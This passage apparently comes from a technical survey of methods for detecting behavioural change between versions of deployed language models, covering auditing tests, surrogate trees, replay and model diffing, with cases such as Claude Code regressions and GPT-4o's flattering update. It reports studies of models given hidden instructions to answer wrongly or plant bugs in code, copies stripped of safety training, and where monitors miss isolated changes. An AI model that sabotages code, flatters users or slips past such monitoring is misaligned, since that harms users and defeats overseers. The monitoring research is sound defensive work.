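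Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, test for a change in one chosen behaviour. The analyst supplies a program that scores each reply from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. Both versions answer the same prompts, and a small neural network φ learns to tell their scores apart. The test treats this as a series of bets that start with a stake of 1. After each prompt,

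new stake = old stake × (1 + φ(old version's score) − φ(new version's score)) / e^ε

Here ε is the largest change considered too small to matter. If the two distributions of scores differ by no more than ε, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The analyst can therefore check the stake after every batch and stop as soon as it reaches 20. Doing the same with an ordinary test, stopping at the first significant result, would produce too many false alarms.

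Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models by fine-tuning and tested the altered copies for higher toxicity. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least altered copies almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for copies that had been altered more. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%. In a second experiment, on translation, the test nearly always distinguished two models after about 100 prompts.

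This method comes closest to detecting a change that matters, because the analyst chooses both the behaviour and the tolerance. But it compares distributions of scores, so it can miss the same kind of change as the disagreement monitor. Suppose the score is 1 for an escalation and 0 otherwise. If version 2 stops escalating any legal threats, the distribution shifts by at most 0.003 on the test's scale, which is less than the smallest nonzero tolerance Richter and colleagues used, 0.0038. If version 2 also starts escalating 300 late-delivery complaints, the two versions' distributions are identical and the test can't detect the change at any tolerance. Richter and colleagues say the test isn't designed for highly isolated changes, although an analyst could run it on legal threats alone.

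In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) use a simple model to tell two language models apart. After a language model answers a question, they ask it about 50 follow-up questions, such as "Are you able to explain your answer?", and record the probability of "yes" for each. A linear classifier trained on these probabilities could often identify almost perfectly which size of model had answered. It could also tell whether the model had hidden instructions to give wrong answers (87% and 93% accuracy for two OpenAI models) or to put bugs into code (99% and 100%). If an interface doesn't reveal probabilities, estimating them by repeated sampling works nearly as well.

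The classifier has to be trained on examples from both models, so the company can't train it until version 2 appears. It could then train the classifier on answers from both versions and check whether it identifies the version behind new answers more often than chance. If it does, the versions differ in how they answer the follow-up questions, but that difference may have nothing to do with refunds.

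| Method | Access needed | Data or cost | What an alarm means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities | $0.14 a year, hourly | Something changed |
| B3IT | Output at very low temperature | $2.20 a year, hourly | Something changed |
| OpenAI's fingerprint field | A field in some responses | No extra calls | The serving configuration changed |
| Text distributions | Output | 11,000 to 22,000 texts per check | Length, tone or style changed |
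| Behavioural shift auditing | Output and a scoring program | About 100 to 2,000 prompts | A chosen score changed by more than the tolerance |
| Follow-up questions | Output, preferably with probabilities | About 50 extra questions per answer | Answers to the follow-up questions differ |
| Paired replay | Output and stored requests | About 1,000 requests for a drift of 0.3%, plus repeats | Decisions on real requests changed |

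### Choosing which requests to replay

An alarm from one of the cheap methods tells the company when to replay its stored requests, and the surrogate can help it decide which ones. The best place to start is the requests on which the tree disagreed with version 1. When there are only two possible decisions, changes fall into two groups:

D₂ − D₁ = share of decisions that moved away from the tree − share that moved towards it

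A changed decision can raise fidelity only if the tree and version 1 disagreed on that request, so all such changes are among the stored disagreements. In the refund example, there are 3,000 disagreements a month, and version 2 decides differently on 300 of them (10%). Replaying 29 disagreements gives a 95% chance of finding a change, while it would take 1,000 random requests to get the same chance. Testers also don't have to think of checking legal threats beforehand.

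The stored disagreements contain none of the decisions that moved away from the tree. Those decisions raise the disagreement rate, so the monitor can detect them if there are enough. After a replay shows how many decisions moved towards the tree, the analyst can use the formula to calculate how many moved away. This reveals changes that cancelled out in the disagreement rate.

A second way to choose requests is to replay 60 from each of the tree's sixteen leaves. This takes 960 requests, about as many as a random replay, but covers the rarely used rules as well as the common ones. If none of the 60 decisions in a leaf changes, the drift there is probably below 5%. The replay should also include requests near the tree's thresholds, such as amounts slightly above or below £200 if the tree splits there, because a small shift in the model's own threshold would change only those decisions.

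Because the replayed requests are a targeted sample, they need to be weighted to estimate the overall drift. Choosing them well also depends on the tree capturing, at least roughly, what the model responds to. A tree fitted to a different prompt would select the wrong requests to replay.

### Changes in deployed models

A well-documented case is the subject of Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had complained for weeks that it was getting worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes:

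| Change | Dates in 2026 | Could replay have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Yes, through Claude Code with default settings |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Only if the replay included the pause |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | Yes, with enough tasks |

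The interface that developers use to call the models directly was unaffected, so B3IT would have found nothing there. Log-probability tracking can't run on Claude models because Anthropic doesn't reveal the probabilities. The company would have had to test the whole product.

Anthropic did test it, but its evaluations at first failed to reproduce the problems. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Several weeks of tests had shown no harm from the instruction to keep replies short, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Drops of that size are easy to miss. If an agent completes half its tasks, detecting a fall of three percentage points takes about 4,400 tasks per version when each version gets different tasks. InfoQ (2026) adds that staff and customers were using different builds of the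 product.

According to InfoQ, a user named Stella Laurenzo analysed ordinary logs from 6,852 sessions and found that Claude had shifted from researching the code first to editing it first, though Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in Laurenzo's report. Logs include conditions that a replay tends to leave out, such as sessions left idle for an hour. A surrogate that predicted whether the agent would research or edit next could have run on the same logs, and its disagreement rate would probably have risen because the shift was common and away from the old behaviour. The tasks may have changed too, so a replay would still have been needed to confirm that the agent was responsible.

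Some changes reach only part of the traffic. In their paper on B3IT, Chauvin and colleagues mention infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks. If only 16% of calls reached the version that ignores legal threats, the refund company would need to replay about 30 legal threats instead of four, or about 6,000 random requests instead of 1,000.

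In April 2025, GPT-4o became unusually flattering and agreeable. Ristea and Mavroudis report that OpenAI blamed a training update that gave too much weight to users' immediate approval, and reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout. If the update reached the API, hourly log-probability tracking would probably have detected a change on the first day, but it would not have shown how the model's behaviour had changed. Behavioural shift auditing could have identified the flattery, but only if someone had already chosen to score it.

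## Finding where two versions differ

In the invented refund example, replaying a month's 100,000 requests would show that version 2 does not escalate 300 requests that version 1 did. The company then has to work out what those 300 requests have in common. To find out, an analyst can compare surrogates of the two versions, fit one tree to the disagreements, grow a joint tree for both versions, or have a language model describe the difference in words.

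### Comparing one surrogate per version

In the refund example, fitting a second tree to version 2 and comparing it with the first would probably reveal nothing, even though this is the most obvious approach. Version 1's tree already missed every escalation of a legal threat. Version 2 escalates none, so its tree is even less likely to predict one.

The two trees may still differ for reasons unrelated to the change, because a new sample can change which of two almost equally good tests a tree uses. *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (Haldar, Saha and colleagues, 2023) shows separate trees for two models that predict diabetes. One tree first tests whether blood glucose is below 133.5, and the other whether it is below 129.5. Nobody can tell from the trees alone whether the models treat glucose differently or the two thresholds were almost equally good.

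It is better to compare the trees' decisions than their questions. *An Approach to Evaluating Learning Algorithms for Decision Trees* (2020) combines two trees into a "distinguishing tree", which checks whether they are equivalent and estimates how much they differ. For two trees with sixteen leaves each, there are at most 256 pairs of leaves to check. But the trees' errors also contribute to the difference:

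disagreement between trees ≤ E₁ + drift + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the rates at which each tree disagrees with its own version. If both are 3% and the drift is 0.3%, the trees could disagree with each other on 0% to 6.3% of requests.

The analyst therefore needs to know how much trees fitted to a single version disagree:

1. Draw several fresh samples of requests and fit a tree to version 1's answers on each.
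2. Do the same for version 2, with the same sample size and settings.
3. Run all the trees on one common set of requests and calculate the disagreement rate for every pair of trees.
4. Subtract the average rate for pairs from the same version from the average rate for pairs from different versions.
5. Shuffle the version labels among the trees and repeat step 4 for every possible grouping.

If few groupings give a difference as large as the actual grouping by version does, the versions probably differ. With three trees per version there are ten groupings, so the p-value can't be lower than 10%. Four trees per version give 35 groupings and a minimum of 2.9%. The trees need fresh samples because trees that share most of their training data are too similar, which makes ordinary variation look like drift.

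*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) used a similar baseline for language models that grade essays. It compared how severely successive versions graded, then randomly flipped the signs of the differences to see how large a shift could arise by chance. All five version changes produced a larger shift than 99% of the random sign flips did.

Fitted weights are easier to compare across versions than trees. Suppose the analyst fits a logistic regression to 10,000 refund requests, with "contains a legal threat" as the only feature. About 50 requests contain a threat, and version 1 escalates 30 of them, which gives the feature a weight of about 3.7 (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 4.2). Version 2 escalates none of them, so the weight becomes strongly negative. In a model with more features, weight can shift between two that usually occur together from one fit to the next while the predictions barely change,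 so comparing weights also requires the refitting baseline.

### Fitting a tree to the disagreements

An analyst can avoid comparing surrogates by modelling the disagreement directly. Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, developed a method called DeltaXplainer for classifiers retrained on new data. It has four steps:

1. Pool the old and new models' training data.
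2. Label each example 1 if the models' predictions differ and 0 if they agree.
3. Fit a decision tree to these labels, limiting only the minimum number of examples per leaf.
4. Turn each leaf that predicts disagreement into a rule, merging conditions on the same feature.

For a language model, stored requests would replace the training data, which outsiders rarely have.

Rida and colleagues tested DeltaXplainer on pairs of random forests. They trained one forest on the first part of a data set. They then altered the second part by adding noise, shuffling values or shifting values by a fixed amount, and trained the other forest on both parts. The table gives average results for data on electricity prices, with precision and recall measured on the disagreements between the forests.

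| Alteration | Minimum leaf size | Precision | Recall | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1 example | 39% | 39% | 62 |
| Noise | 1% of examples | 52% | 25% | 2 |
| Shuffling | 1 example | 55% | 51% | 550 |
| Shuffling | 1% of examples | 57% | 51% | 30 |
| Shift | 1 example | 86% | 84% | 45 |
| Shift | 1% of examples | 86% | 82% | 8 |

The shift was easy to describe because it changed predictions in a few compact regions. Shuffling produced many scattered disagreements, and the rules missed about half of them.

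The method did worst when disagreements were rare. On three versions of a simulated loan task with added noise, the forests disagreed on roughly 1% of cases, judging by the figures. The trees were 98% to 99% accurate, but even with no minimum leaf size they found only 1% to 12% of the disagreements, with a precision of 5% to 21%. When each leaf had to hold at least 1% of the examples, Rida and colleagues got no rules.

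The same limit would make the method useless in the refund example. Each leaf would have to contain at least 1% of the requests, or 1,000, and only 300 decisions changed, so "unchanged" would be the majority in every leaf. The tree would predict "unchanged" for every request and be right 99.7% of the time.

With smaller leaves, the result depends on the features. If "contains a legal threat" is one of them, splitting on it reduces the impurity of the labels from 0.0060 to 0.0024. This creates a leaf of 500 requests, of which 300 changed, and a rule with 100% recall and 60% precision. When the analyst fitted a tree to version 1's decisions, the refund amount was a better first question. The main advantage of modelling disagreements directly is that the amount matters much less, because both versions respond to it in much the same way.

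Now suppose the tree can use only the structured fields, and 200 of the 300 requests whose decisions changed are among the 10,000 requests for large amounts. The decision changed on 2% of the requests for large amounts and 0.1% of the rest. If the tree splits on amount, "unchanged" is the majority in both leaves, so the tree still gives no rule for when the decision changes.

### Reweighting and noise

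A common remedy for rare labels is to give them more weight. If each changed request counts 332 times, the changed and unchanged requests have equal total weight, and a leaf predicts "changed" whenever its real rate of change is above 0.3%. The tree with only structured fields would then flag all requests for large amounts. Its recall would be 67%, but 98% of the requests it flagged would be unchanged. The rule for legal threats would stay the same, with 60% precision.

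Reweighting therefore produces candidate rules but adds no information. It also makes chance patterns look stronger. In a replay of 10,000 requests, about 30 decisions would have changed, and with reweighting, one changed request could make a leaf with 300 unchanged requests predict "changed". The analyst should require several changed requests per leaf and report the unweighted rate for each rule.

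Noise in the target model also produces differences when the model has not changed. Suppose 7,000 borderline requests a month get different answers on 40% of repeated calls, which gives 2,800 differences. Separating these requests from the rest reduces impurity by 0.020, about six times as much as separating the legal threats, so the tree would first describe where the model's answers are inconsistent.

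Signed labels avoid this. The analyst labels a request −1 if only version 1 escalated it, +1 if only version 2 did, and 0 otherwise, then fits a regression tree, which predicts the average label in each leaf. Differences due to noise are equally likely in both directions, so they average about zero among the borderline requests. Requests with legal threats average −0.6, which means version 2 escalates fewer of them. Real changes in opposite directions can also cancel out within a leaf, so fitting both kinds of tree is worthwhile.

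### Confirming a rule on new requests

A rule found by searching needs to be tested on requests that the search did not use. Suppose one tree gives the rule "contains a legal threat" and another gives "asks for a large amount". The analyst can collect or write 20 new requests with a threat and a small amount, and 20 with a large amount and no threat, then send them to both versions. If the first rule is right, the two versions should decide differently on about 12 requests in the first group and almost none in the second.

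If noise makes 2.8% of decisions differ, four or more differences in a group of 20 would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. If ten candidate rules are tested this way, the chance of confirming at least one by luck is about 2%. A further check is to remove the threat from each letter and send it again. The difference between versions should disappear if the threat caused it.

This test shows that the rule finds changed decisions, but not that it finds all of them. To check whether it finds them all, the analyst has to count how many changed decisions in a separate replay fall outside the rule.

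### Growing one tree for both versions

A rule that describes where two models disagree doesn't show how either makes its other decisions. *What Changed?*, a 2021 paper by Nair, Mattetti and colleagues, compares two models in a way people can interpret, using a set of rules for each. According to Haldar and colleagues, this method steers the second set towards the first and requires a one-to-one match between the rules in the two sets, which may not exist.

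Haldar and colleagues instead grow a *joint surrogate tree*, in which the two models share questions for as long as possible:

1. Collect both models' decisions on the same inputs.
2. At each node, find the question that gives the lowest total impurity for the two sets of decisions, and use it for both models.
3. If one more question could perfectly separate either model's decisions, or those decisions are already all the same, stop sharing and grow a separate branch for each model.
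4. Stop at a maximum depth, which was six in the main experiments.
5. Where the branches separate, find every pair of leaves, one per model, that have different decisions and can apply to the same input. Each pair gives a rule for where the models differ.

Step 3 is a simple version of a more general condition. The models separate if

I₁ + I₂ ≤ α × I_joint

where I₁ and I₂ are the lowest impurities that each model can reach with its own best question, and I_joint is the lowest total they can reach with a shared one. If α is 1, the models always separate at the first node, which amounts to fitting two separate trees. Lower values favour sharing.

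Haldar and colleagues compared 26 pairs of ordinary classifiers on 13 tabular data sets. The joint trees needed 21 rules on average, compared with 337 for separate trees. Precision was about the same, but the joint trees' recall was 23% lower in relative terms. The table shows five of the pairs. The "direct tree" is fitted to the disagreements, as in DeltaXplainer.

| Data set | Share of inputs on which the models disagree | Separate trees: F1 (rules) | Joint tree: F1 (rules) | Direct tree: F1 |
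|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wine | 52% | 0.63 (564) | 0.55 (40) | 0.64 |
| Adult income | 20% | 0.92 (70) | 0.92 (18) | 0.92 |
| Magic telescope | 11% | 0.39 (283) | 0.24 (11) | 0.14 |
| Waveform | 11% | 0.22 (725) | 0.04 (9) | 0.07 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 6% | 0.12 (54) | 0.12 (6) | 0.00 |

The paper reports that F1 was 90% higher on average for joint trees than for direct trees. A few pairs with very low scores, such as 0.19 against 0.03, account for most of the average gain, and the median gain was only about 6%. All three methods did badly on the tic-tac-toe pair, where disagreement was still 20 times as common as in the refund example.

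Haldar and colleagues also planted changes by altering the training labels of examples that met a secret rule, then retraining the model. Joint trees recovered the rule more often than separate trees, and both did better when more labels changed. A rule counted as recovered if its similarity to the planted one was at least 0.3, which is a lenient standard.

In a case study, the joint tree revealed a side effect of an attempt to make an advertising model fairer. The original model already overestimated how many people who didn't own homes would respond to an advertisement. The corrected model predicted responses from non-homeowners outside the ages of 25 to 34, for whom the original had not predicted a response.

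A joint tree has a serious weakness in the refund example. It favours questions that explain both versions' decisions, so it neglects the question about legal threats, which matters only to version 1. Splitting on legal threats reduces total impurity by about 0.003, compared with about 0.010 for splitting on the amount. If a node did isolate the threats, the branches would separate there, because version 2 never escalates them, and the tree would give the right rule. But if version 1 had escalated only 40% of threats, both branches would predict "don't escalate", and the tree would show no difference although 200 decisions had changed.

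### Descriptions in words

Rida and colleagues tested their methods only on tabular classifiers, as did Haldar and colleagues. Haldar and colleagues say that comparing models of language remains an open problem, because the features are generally not interpretable. Labelling each request with the concepts it contains would be one way to get interpretable features.

A language model can also write the description. In *VERBA*, Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025) gave language models a table of inputs with two classifiers' predictions and asked them to describe how the classifiers differ. To check a description, they gave it to another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, along with new inputs and one classifier's predictions, and asked it to predict the other classifier's output.

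Language models wrote and checked the descriptions, but the models being described were logistic regressions, decision trees and small neural networks trained on tables. In one test on blood donation data, pairs of logistic regression classifiers disagreed on 20% to 25% of cases. Using Gemini 2.0 Flash's descriptions, Llama correctly predicted the second classifier's output on 64% of the cases where the two disagreed and 83% of those where they agreed, or about 79% overall. Copying the first classifier's prediction would have been right 75% to 80% of the time.

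Because this task has two classes, we can treat the description as a detector of disagreements, with a recall of 64% and a precision of about 52%. With the same error rates and a drift of 0.3%, precision would fall to about 1%. Descriptions improved when the writer could also see the structure of the decision trees, which isn't possible for a closed language model. With Gemini, accuracy rose to 75% on disagreements and 94% on agreements.

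*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compares language models. The method groups prompts by topic and collects both models' replies. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of replies and proposes a difference. A second language model then reads the proposal and held-out replies, without knowing which model wrote each reply, and scores how well each one fits the proposal's description of each model. The proposal passes if the scores separate the two models significantly, after a correction meant to keep false discoveries to about 5% of passing proposals.

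To test the method, they secretly instructed one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to adopt a persona and compared it with an unaltered copy. They used 36 personas, with four runs each. In every run, at least one description identified the persona, but on average only 65% of the prompt groups produced such a description. Nearly all the other groups also produced a description that passed the statistical test, but it usually named a related, less specific trait. A description can therefore pass the test and still miss the main change.

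Fewer proposals passed when the models differed in less obvious ways. On one set of 135 prompt groups, about 108 passed for a Llama model retrained on another model's reasoning, and about 41 passed for a model with edited factual knowledge. For the edited model, the proposals that passed correctly ranked a reply from one model against a reply from the other only 63% of the time, where chance is 50%.

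*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods of comparing models on replies to 1,000 real user prompts. In the first, a language model lists the differences between each pair of replies, a program groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group. The second applies a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a neural network's internal activity into more interpretable features, to a separate model that reads the replies. Neither method needs access to the internals of the models being compared, because both work from the replies.

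They checked each description on 500 new prompts with a language model as judge, using two measures:

frequency = (prompts where the judge sees the described behaviour) / (all prompts)

accuracy = (prompts where the predicted model shows it more) / (prompts where the judge sees it)

Earlier work combined how often a behaviour appears and how accurately it identifies the model into one score. A behaviour that appears in 10% of replies and always identifies the right model then scores the same as one that appears in every reply and identifies it 55% of the time. The first is far more useful for detecting drift in rare cases.

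The methods found real differences between two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A direct count confirmed that the preview release used tables in 13.9% of replies and the stable release in 0.7%. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the description "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" was accurate every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 prompts (3.4%). For another altered model, a description about making more factual errors matched the wrong model in 28% of the cases where it applied.

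That model, a version of Gemma, had been trained to assume that its user is female, but neither method detected this. Kempf and colleagues later found that few of the prompts could reveal the assumption and it rarely appeared even on those. They caution that their measures apply only to the differences a method reports, not to those it misses.

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) also compares language models, but it looks for kinds of text that are easier for one model to generate than for another, such as "were" in "if you were". This is less relevant to the question of which decisions changed. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses a format better suited to that question. Its prompt for an automated auditor requires each hypothesis to state both the kind of query and the expected response.

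In the refund example, a random sample of 1,000 requests would contain about three changed decisions, too few for a comparison in words to detect reliably. The company should instead run a larger or targeted replay, give the language model the requests whose decisions changed along with a similar number whose decisions didn't, and ask what distinguishes them. It can then test each answer on new requests, as it would test a rule from a tree.
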